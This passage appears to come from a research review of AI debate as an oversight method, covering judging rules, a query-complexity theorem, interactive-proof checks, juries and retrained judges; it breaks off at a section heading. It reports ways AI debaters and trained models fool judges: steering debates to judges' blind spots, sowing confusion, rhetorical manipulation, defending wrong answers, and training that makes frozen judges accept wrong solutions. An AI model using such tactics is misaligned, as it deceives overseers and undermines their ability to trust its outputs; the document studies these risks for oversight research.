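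It is also unclear what the judge should conclude from a concession. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted a conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, but the researchers were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. For example, an honest debater might have an 85% chance of winning if it concedes a petty objection, and an 80% chance if it stakes the whole debate on that objection. The debater should therefore concede, even though the judge would have rejected the objection 80% of the time.

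Small claims can also be hard to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Barnes and colleagues let the judge read earlier rounds for context, which should help but brings back some of the material that the rule was supposed to make irrelevant.

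### Voting by belief or by rule

In an online discussion in July 2020, researchers disagreed about whether a judge should vote for the answer it believes or follow strict rules about which statements the debaters had supported, challenged and refuted. They used the example of a judge that can add only two numbers at a time and has to decide the sum of a long list. Alice says the sum is 92, while Bob says it is 91 and that the two halves add up to 50 and 41. If the debaters keep dividing the disputed half, they eventually reach two numbers that the judge can add.

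The participant who started the discussion argued that voting by belief gives a poor training signal both early and late in training. Early on, both debaters say many false things, so the judge has no reason to trust Bob's figures for the two halves. If the figures don't change the judge's mind, training doesn't reward Bob for providing them. Alice may not be rewarded for catching Bob in a lie either, because his being wrong about one half wouldn't show that her total is right.

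Late in training, the judge may trust one debater too much. If Alice always answers first, she can choose the correct answer and leave Bob to defend a wrong one. Once the judge learns that the first answer is usually right, it has little reason to take Bob's objections seriously, which leaves Alice little reason to stay honest.

Strict judging rules can reward good habits sooner. In competitive debating, unanswered statements count as true and refuted ones as false. Under this rule, Bob benefits from giving the two halves unless Alice answers him. But the rule also rewards whoever speaks last, even if what they say is false.

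Under another possible rule, a debater loses by being the first to say something the judge recognises as false. The same participant liked this rule at first but then found a way around it. Alice can say "92", accuse Bob of lying, and refuse to explain. The judge can't refute anything she has said, while she can attack each figure Bob provides.

One of the researchers behind the OpenAI rules replied that the judge's trust should depend on how many rounds remain. With no rounds left, the judge makes its best guess and accepts supporting claims only if they are self-evident. With N + 1 rounds left and no challenge, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended each of their statements in a debate of N rounds. If someone challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement and the outcome depends on it. Bob would beat Alice under this rule because he supported his answer, while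 she neither supported hers nor challenged his figures.

The researcher acknowledged that the assumption is false at the start of training, and that nobody yet knows how much a judge can infer from a claim that would survive N rounds. But if debate works, the two approaches should eventually agree, because the answer that wins under the rules will also be the one the judge has most reason to believe. The group was also revising its rules so that debaters would return to the original question after settling a disputed claim. The rules would still penalize a debater for making a claim they couldn't defend, but the judge would consider the other debaters' arguments again.

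Another participant defended voting by belief. They suggested that developers could first train the debaters on human debates, so that they start with some skill, and assign sides on yes-or-no questions, so that the judge doesn't know in advance which debater is likely to be right. The critic agreed that assigning sides would greatly reduce the problem, but pointed out that the most useful answer to a yes-or-no question is often "it depends" or "the question rests on a mistake".

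The discussion didn't include an experiment, and the choice may depend on the stage of training. Rules seem more useful early on, when the judge has little reason to believe anyone. They also depend on the judge following them, which is doubtful for AI judges. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language, but it still swayed the judge.

### How few bits a judge has to read

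In *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities studied mathematically how little of a debate a judge can read and still reach the right verdict.

A question can be represented as a function f that turns an input of n bits into 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns adding bits to a transcript, which can be as long as they need. The judge reads one bit at a time from the input or the transcript, and can choose each bit based on what it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must be able to read for the honest debater to have a strategy that always wins.

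The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

Debate can efficiently decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not its content. For every problem in the class, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

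#### A circuit with a million gates

The researchers also give an exact bound for functions that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which calculates one bit from two others. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with s gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log(s) + 3.

To see why, suppose Alice argues that the result is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1:

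1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's own figures make the final result 1, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log₂ s bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks whether they fit together.

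With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the gate number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads at most 23 bits in total. If Bob points to an AND gate for which Alice has written two inputs of 1 and an output of 0, she loses.

The same researchers analyse a debate that narrows much as the physics debates do. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns choosing an input to follow, until they reach a single bit of the original question. The judge has to read every choice, so the number of bits the judge reads depends on how many layers the circuit has. If the million gates form 1,000 layers, the bound is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 when Alice writes out a million bits to cover every gate.

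The same trick extends the result to all of PSPACE/poly when applied to the judge of an ordinary debate, whose procedure is itself a circuit of polynomial size. The new judge checks one gate of that circuit and doesn't have to follow the debate.

#### How close this is to the minimum

A judge that reads ℓ bits can use fewer than 2ˡ different positions, however it chooses them. If every one of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge therefore has to read at least about log₂ n bits, which is 20 for an input of a million bits. Choosing positions at random hardly helps, since a judge that does so still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, even if it may be wrong a third of the time.

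*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a judge can decide a debate about a million-bit input by reading about 20 bits, however complex the problem. The theorem guarantees this only up to a constant factor. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the exact bound is 43 bits.

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs much more than the minimum number of bits, and proving it would be difficult. If a problem needed log₂ n + 6 bits, the bound above would imply that any circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

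#### What the theorem assumes

The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a faulty gate. Real debaters might face an obfuscated argument, and the researchers list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Training may also fail to find the strategies that a theorem relies on. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the prover-estimator game on reasoning tasks about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

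The judge also has to read every bit correctly. If it misreads 1% of bits, it will make at least one mistake in 21% of debates with 23 bits. Misreading the gate number is especially harmful because the judge then checks the wrong gate. Alice's values there are probably correct, in which case she wins with a false answer.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can write a person's judgement as a circuit, so Alice can't give Bob one to check. The researchers raise a similar problem with AI judges whose inner workings the debaters can't use. They also leave open how to count questions that depend on human values. Doubly-efficient debate counts human judgements instead of bits, which is probably closer to the real effort involved, since a person can take an hour to answer a question with a one-bit answer.

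### Judging only the final answer

In the DeepMind experiment and the programming tests by Elasky and colleagues, the judge decided only whether the proposer's final answer or program was correct, regardless of who argued better.

Suppose Alice correctly calculates that a tank holds 240 litres but also writes "3 × 80 = 250" in a line she never uses. If the judge decides the debate by the last disputed claim, Bob can attack that line and win. If the judge rules only on the final answer, the slip shouldn't matter. Ruling on the final answer protects correct answers from petty objections, provided the judge can tell that an objection is petty.

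It also rewards correct answers that Alice reached by luck. On a question with four options, a random guess gets full reward a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning accompanied it. The judge also can no longer settle the debate just by finding a mistake.

A judge limited to a yes-or-no verdict can still rely on the critic's opinion, as some judges in the programming tests did. Elasky and colleagues describe debate as a targeted tool for domains where answers can be verified, and don't assume that their result extends to fuzzier questions. If the question is whether an essay treats its subject fairly, for example, the judge may have no final answer to check.

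### Accepting only claims that pass set checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a rule for people who have to decide whether to trust a single language model. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, who wrote the paper, adapt this to a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. Acceptance depends only on checks that the claim has passed:

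1. The model makes a claim, which stays fixed along with any records it refers to.
2. The person sets a maximum number of rounds and an acceptable probability δ of accepting a false claim.
3. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the necessary details, and the person carries out the check.
4. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim immediately.
5. If it passes, the person multiplies a score, which starts at 1, by 1/q̄.
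6. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The value of a check depends on how likely a false claim is to pass it:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly, and c is the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly. The person may also ask for explanations, but these don't add to the score, so a persuasive explanation doesn't benefit the model by itself.

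If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so the score doesn't increase on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't increase on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, if δ = 0.05, the person accepts the claim at a score of 20 and has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. This bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

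#### Checking a conference schedule

In the paper's main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but Lee is due to give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sit on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser checks whether Lee can attend both, the recorded times show the conflict, whatever the model claims.

But the organiser may not think of checking Lee. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser picks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, a correctly performed check misses it 99% of the time. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991, and the number of passed checks needed is

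log 20 / −log 0.991 ≈ 332.

An organiser with time for 20 checks would have to reject every schedule. Going through the list systematically would be better in this case. Checking every requirement twice takes 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, misses a lone conflict only 1% of the time.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. The paper proves that a true claim is at least as likely to pass as the model is to answer adequately and the person to check correctly in every round. At 90% reliability per round, this guaranteed minimum is practically zero after 332 rounds. The real chance could be much higher, since a mistake doesn't always cause a rejection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

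Random checks work much better when each has a good chance of catching an error. To check a product of two matrices, for example, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. The researchers compare five such tests with multiplying the matrices directly, using the same total effort. Their targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones:

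| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The direct method would be perfect if the person never made mistakes, but here its result depends entirely on one long calculation. However, the researchers assumed the figures for human reliability. If they halve the mental load assumed for direct multiplication, the direct method meets both targets and beats the random tests on true claims.

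A reviewer will also want to follow up on suspicious answers, which gives the model some influence over what gets checked. The researchers suggest mixing follow-up questions with random checks at a rate fixed in advance, and counting only the protection that the random checks provide. If half of the organiser's checks were random, the schedule would need about twice as many passes.

#### Surviving a conversation is weaker evidence

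The paper also includes simulations in which a second language model questions the first and decides whether to accept its answer. This verifier chose its own challenges and didn't use the scoring rule, so the simulations show what happens when an answer only has to survive a conversation. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the first answer without any change to it:

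| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. The researchers suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

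In another test, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 6.1% of these answers. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, but the test covered only two ways of deceiving the verifier, while the theorem covers every possible strategy.

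A claim can pass every set check and still be wrong in a way that matters. The conference example allows sessions to follow each other without a break. If Lee had two consecutive sessions on opposite sides of town, the schedule would meet every listed requirement and still be impossible. The records might also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to the claim as the reviewer has formalised it, and nobody has yet tested the procedure with people.

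### Withholding a verdict

The judge can also decline to decide. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, his 2023 talk, Samuel Bowman describes a debate in which this is the normal response to an incomplete case:

1. Two debaters argue for opposite answers and support their factual claims with evidence.
2. The judge discusses the question with both of them.
3. If the case for one answer is fully satisfactory, the judge gives that answer a high probability.
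4. Otherwise, the judge stays at 50-50, even if one debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections.

The judge's probability determines the debaters' rewards. If the judge gives one debater a 75% chance of being right, that debater gets a small reward and the other a small penalty. At 50-50, neither gains from having been more eloquent. Bowman accepts that many debates will remain unresolved, as long as the judge is right about the rest. He thinks that if a model suggests a molecule for a new drug and nobody knows why, the suggestion is fairly useless anyway.

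The hidden-story debates at New York University give some idea of how much it might help to withhold verdicts when the judge is unsure. Judges were right in about 84% of cases and confidently wrong in 6% or 7%, so they were wrong without much confidence in roughly 9% or 10%. Withholding those low-confidence verdicts would have removed more than half of the errors, but also any correct verdicts about which the judge was equally unsure. The confident errors would have remained, even though the participants had come in for several hours a week over several months. Bowman concludes that there is no easy way left to make the method highly reliable.

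He therefore wants to keep both the opposing debater and the high standard of evidence. If a single model only had to present a case that looked conclusive, the judge would have to notice any flaws alone.

Withholding verdicts also creates a new way to avoid losing. A debater with the wrong answer would normally receive a penalty, so 50-50 is a good result for it. To get that result, it only has to confuse the judge enough that the other side's case seems incomplete. Barnes and colleagues listed delay and confusion among the dishonest strategies that worried them. Penalising both debaters for an unresolved debate would discourage this, but it would also give them a shared interest in agreeing on a convincing story.

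The standard of proof may be too high at the start of training. If inexperienced debaters almost never make a conclusive case, nearly every debate ends at 50-50 and they learn nothing from it. Voting by belief has the same problem, but less severely. A developer could begin with easier questions or a lower standard, though this would reward some incomplete arguments.

Some correct answers may never meet the standard because the simplest argument for them is too complex for any person to follow. The judge then leaves the question open, which wastes the debate but does no other harm. Bowman also worries about subjects or types of argument on which people keep making the same mistake however much they practise. There, a judge may feel certain of a false case, and raising the standard of evidence won't help.

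## Predictable judge errors, juries and retrained judges

People make some mistakes again and again. In a debate, these do more damage than occasional mistakes, because a debater can learn which questions cause them. Suppose a debate can end on any of 20 small questions. One judge gets each question wrong 5% of the time. Another always gets 19 of them right and the twentieth wrong. Both are right 95% of the time on average, but a debater who knows which question the second judge gets wrong can try to end every debate on it.

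Asking a judge again also helps only against random errors. If the first judge rules three times independently, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, whereas the second judge would repeat its mistake each time.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that this makes debate vulnerable because debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. An honest opponent will try to steer away from them, but may not get to choose. In the 2019 physics debates, for example, the rules let the dishonest debater pick the objection that decided the outcome.

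Psychologists have already documented many of these errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges favoured evidence for what they already believed, stuck too closely to the first number they heard, and neglected how common something is in general. Text about these findings may well be in a language model's training data before anyone trains it to debate.

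### A judge with errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, modelled such a judge in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute. In theory, a debate is a shortcut through a much longer procedure, M, which would reach a conclusion by asking a human judge, H, many small questions. If H makes random errors, M can repeat questions. If H is systematically wrong about something, M has to use other questions that avoid the error, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

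He therefore starts with a simpler procedure that would be safe if H had no systematic errors, and adds an assumption about how common they are:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong. Instead, Irving lets the critic, Bob, decide where the errors are:

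1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate her claim as usual.
3. Whenever the debate puts a question from Bob's set to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

Bob can choose which questions the judge gets wrong, up to a fraction ε of them. If Alice still wins, her win didn't depend on the judge's real errors, provided the judge really errs on no more than that fraction. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors Bob could choose.

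Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he changes that answer and wins. If it depends on a majority of 301 answers, all of them in her favour, he can change only 100, which leaves her a majority of 201. The rule favours cases that rest on many separate points, as with stable arguments in prover-estimator debate.

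#### Which questions count

The guarantee depends heavily on μ. One candidate for μ is the mix of questions people ordinarily face. Suppose 1% of these questions involve conditional probability, and people get all of those wrong and the rest right. Their error rate is then only 1%. But if the debaters learn to end every debate on a question about conditional probability, the judge will always be wrong.

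The other candidate is the mix of questions that trained debaters ask the judge. A developer can observe this mix, but still has to assume that the judge usually answers the questions correctly. The mix will presumably change as training continues.

A commenter described a case in which the rule gives Bob too much power. The judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If μ covers all programs equally, the answers relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overrule them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the judge. This assumes Bob sees the topic before choosing his set.

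#### Using a saved copy of Bob

Bob's set could be far too large to write down, so Irving proposes a solution that resembles cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the question. It then samples questions from μ and asks Cliff whether he would reject the judge's answer to each, to check that he doesn't reject too many. During the debate, it restores Cliff to his saved state each time the judge answers a question, and lets Bob change the answer only if Cliff rejects it. Since Cliff doesn't know how the debate has gone, Bob can't change which answers he claims are errors to suit his argument.

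The drawback is that Cliff must work out a great deal in advance. Irving would prefer to build up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate narrows, but doesn't know how, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question. It is also unclear what the rule achieves when debaters have limited computing power.

Another commenter asked how anyone could set ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion was to have teams with more time and expertise answer a sample of the questions, and see how often the judge disagrees with them. The other was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the most cautious ε that still leaves debate useful, but provides no evidence that the judge's error rate is below it.

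### Rhetoric that shifts the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rhetoric sways human judges. It used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model gave a judge who had not read the story an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

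The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story and 16 altered versions. In each altered version, one side used one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** the debater makes an early fact the point of reference and keeps returning to it.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- **Length:** the debater adds a second supporting reason, with its own facts.
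- **Fallacy:** the debater relies on faulty logic, such as a false choice between two options.

They gave the techniques equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. They recruited 400 people to judge one debate each, offered a bonus for a correct verdict, and analysed the answers of 369.

The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer arguments contained an additional reason.

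The researchers analysed written explanations from 196 judges who had read an altered debate. Of these judges, 121 (62%) sided with the debater using a biased argument. Many of the 121 would have chosen that side anyway, since the figure would have been about 50% if the technique had no effect. Among all 297 judges of altered debates, including those who gave no explanation, 59% sided with that debater.

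Judges chose the first speaker in 71% of plain debates, 67% of debates where the first speaker used a technique, and 50% of debates where the second speaker used one. So the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

Judges identified the culprit only about half the time, whether or not the debate was altered. The techniques helped the truthful side as often as the other side, so average accuracy didn't fall. In training, however, a technique that wins votes for either side earns a reward whether or not that side is truthful, so both debaters have a reason to learn it.

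#### How well the test represents a debate

Liu and colleagues selected the altered debates in advance, keeping one only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away. Their result therefore estimates the effect of promising manipulations, not typical ones.

They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not tell the judge that an argument was a false choice or mere jargon. This kept the comparison clean but removed one of the main protections debate is supposed to offer. On the other hand, the debaters were prompted to use these techniques, and a model trained on thousands of verdicts might find more effective ones.

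Asking judges to watch for manipulation may not help much. When asked afterwards, only 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used a technique. Those judges had sided with it less often than the others had (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate. Nearly half of the people who read a plain debate also thought they had noticed bias. Familiarity with the technique made no difference, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

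Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But they fixed the order within each story, so they were comparing one pair of stories with another. Differences between the stories may account for some of the gap, since accuracy among judges who explained their verdicts ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest.

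The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' most practical suggestion, to direct judges towards certain kinds of evidence. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In a story about a stolen necklace, where marks on the carpet were an important clue, the figures were 85% and 25%. In another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The checklist they propose, covering evidence, logic and replies to objections, might still help, but they didn't test one.

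### Beliefs the judge already holds

A judge may also come to the debate with a false belief about its subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studies whether debate corrects such beliefs, using ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to get more specific questions wrong too, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

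Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. The advisors were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In a debate, each had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time. About half the judges began with the correct general belief.

The human study included 507 judgments across five conditions: debate, debate followed by a question on a related topic, consultancy, discussion among people, and discussion between a person and two language models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate alone. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

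The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence that debate leads people to the truth than it first appears. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain could have come from people guessing again. The percentages correspond to 53 correct verdicts out of 92 after debate, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 47% and 67%. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

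When the final question was about a related topic, accuracy was 58.4%. This is close to the accuracy on the original topic, so the correction may carry over, but 58.4% isn't clearly better than guessing either. Confidence was a more useful guide here than in the detective study. Keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74% in the combined debate and discussion data.

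#### Why the debaters didn't know

Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but hid them from the debaters. A debater who knew that a judge doubted the existence of supersonic airliners could have built its case around that doubt. If the judge then answered wrongly, nobody could tell whether the debate had failed to correct the belief or the debater had exploited it. Hiding the beliefs also meant that judges on both sides of a question could read the same debates, so differences between the judges weren't due to different arguments.

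The same choice makes the test easier than debate training would be. A trained debater doesn't need to be told the judge's beliefs, because it can infer common ones from the verdicts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case, not the worst case that debaters could bring about.

#### Mixed results for model judges

When the judges were language models with no prompted belief, debate helped some and harmed others:

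| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could add little information. This fits the earlier finding that debate helps most when it gives the judge information. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reported gains for some pairings of models but not others, although its critics could agree with a correct solution.

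The researchers then used prompts to give the models true or false general beliefs. Debate tended to strengthen whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had received. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among copies with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. However, the prompts told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so some models that appeared stubborn may have been following the first instruction.

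### Juries

A designer can also give the verdict to several judges. If three jurors are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that all three jurors are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. For p = 0.4, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288, or about 35%. With seven jurors, these figures become 87% and 29%. Adding jurors therefore makes the majority more accurate if each juror is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

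Adding jurors can make a jury less accurate on questions that mislead most of them, even if each juror is usually right. Suppose each juror is right 90% of the time on three quarters of questions but only 10% of the time on the rest, which mislead nearly everyone. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right about 74% of the time, instead of the 78% it would reach if each juror were 70% likely to be right on every question, and adding more jurors can't raise accuracy above 75%. On the misleading questions, the majority of three is right less than 3% of the time. If debaters can steer every debate to a misleading question, replacing one judge with a jury of three reduces accuracy from 10% to 3%.

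Voudouris proposed "debate-by-jury" with this limitation in mind. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors that jurors share. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. It leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Experiments by Carro and colleagues provide some early evidence on all four questions.

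#### Voting

Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts into group votes. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, they were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. If votes count in proportion to confidence, one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 40% and 45% confident.

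Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any method for human judges, but it barely beat a simple majority. The percentages are consistent with 47 correct verdicts out of 72 for weighted voting and 45 for a simple majority. Both figures come from reanalysing judgments that people had already made in other conditions, so they aren't a separate test.

These results fit the theory for independent jurors who are slightly better than chance. They don't test the main risk in that theory, because the debaters weren't looking for errors that the whole jury shared. Confidence weighting could make that risk worse. In the detective study, more confident judges were somewhat more likely to side with the debater using a biased argument.

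#### Discussion

Talking to each other didn't help the human jurors. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, though the gain could be due to chance.

When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The starting figure is near 50% because the researchers gave the majority a false belief in half the panels, so it doesn't indicate how accurate such a jury would normally be. In panels where most members had the true belief, accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%, as members with the wrong answer talked others out of the right one.

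Jurors mostly conformed to the majority. When they didn't have to reach a consensus, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. Minority jurors gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time, although those with the correct answer were more confident to begin with.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar danger when they examined four biases in model judges, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to side with the majority. When the judges debated among themselves, their biases grew sharply after the first round. Collecting votes before the judges talk avoids this and requires no extra resources.

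Carro and colleagues made some panels from several models and gave the members different demographic descriptions. In panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical copies became slightly less accurate. The researchers varied the models and the descriptions together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Increasing panel size from three to seven made no reliable difference, as one would expect if most of the additional jurors shared the same errors.

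### How fast training finds a judge's errors

A developer who uses a frozen judge needs to know how long its verdicts will stay useful. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small language models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems, with no opposing debater. A frozen judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the answer was correct.

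Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had argued that such training has a structural weakness, because a judge's opinion of an answer it has just been shown doesn't track whether the answer is correct. Wang's results fit this argument. In one sample, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

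To measure how badly training had fooled a judge, Wang looked at the share of wrong answers it accepted:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training, and F is the share it accepts later. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% later, h is 0.59/0.73, or about 0.81. An h of 1 means the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

The table shows the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on. The last column is h, averaged over the last 50 of those steps of training:

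| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |

Within the Qwen family, training fooled larger judges less. But the last three judges are about the same size, and training fooled one of them more than twice as much as another, so a developer can't choose a judge by size alone.

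Wang asked whether how quickly training fools a judge depends on the judge itself or on its advantage over the model in training. If the advantage matters most, a judge should last longer against a model much weaker than itself. One judge had about six times as many parameters as the model in training, and the other had about five times as many. Training fooled the first judge sooner, reaching h = 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second. The second judge had the smaller advantage but was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

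This is inconclusive evidence against the simplest version of the advantage theory. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, better judges ended up less badly fooled. But Wang couldn't separate the effect of a judge's quality on the speed of the process from the effect of its advantage. Nearly all the judges were also larger than the models they supervised, whereas Kenton and colleagues were concerned with judges weaker than the models. Only one of Wang's pairings came close to testing that case.

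The experiment also leaves out debate's main defences. An opponent could have pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31. In the DeepMind experiment, adding a critic with a word limit delayed the decline of the judge's verdicts.

### Retraining the judge

One remedy for a judge whose errors stay the same throughout training is to keep updating the judge. In August 2026, researchers tried this in a new version of the 2018 image experiment, in which a weak judge sees only a few pixels. They also added consultancy, since the original had compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels.

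They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. In consultancy, a single advisor named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an advisor named an answer and a critic chose two of the four cells. As in 2018, the advisors were search procedures that looked for the best moves against the judge. The main measure was how often the advisor's own answer was correct.

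#### With a frozen judge

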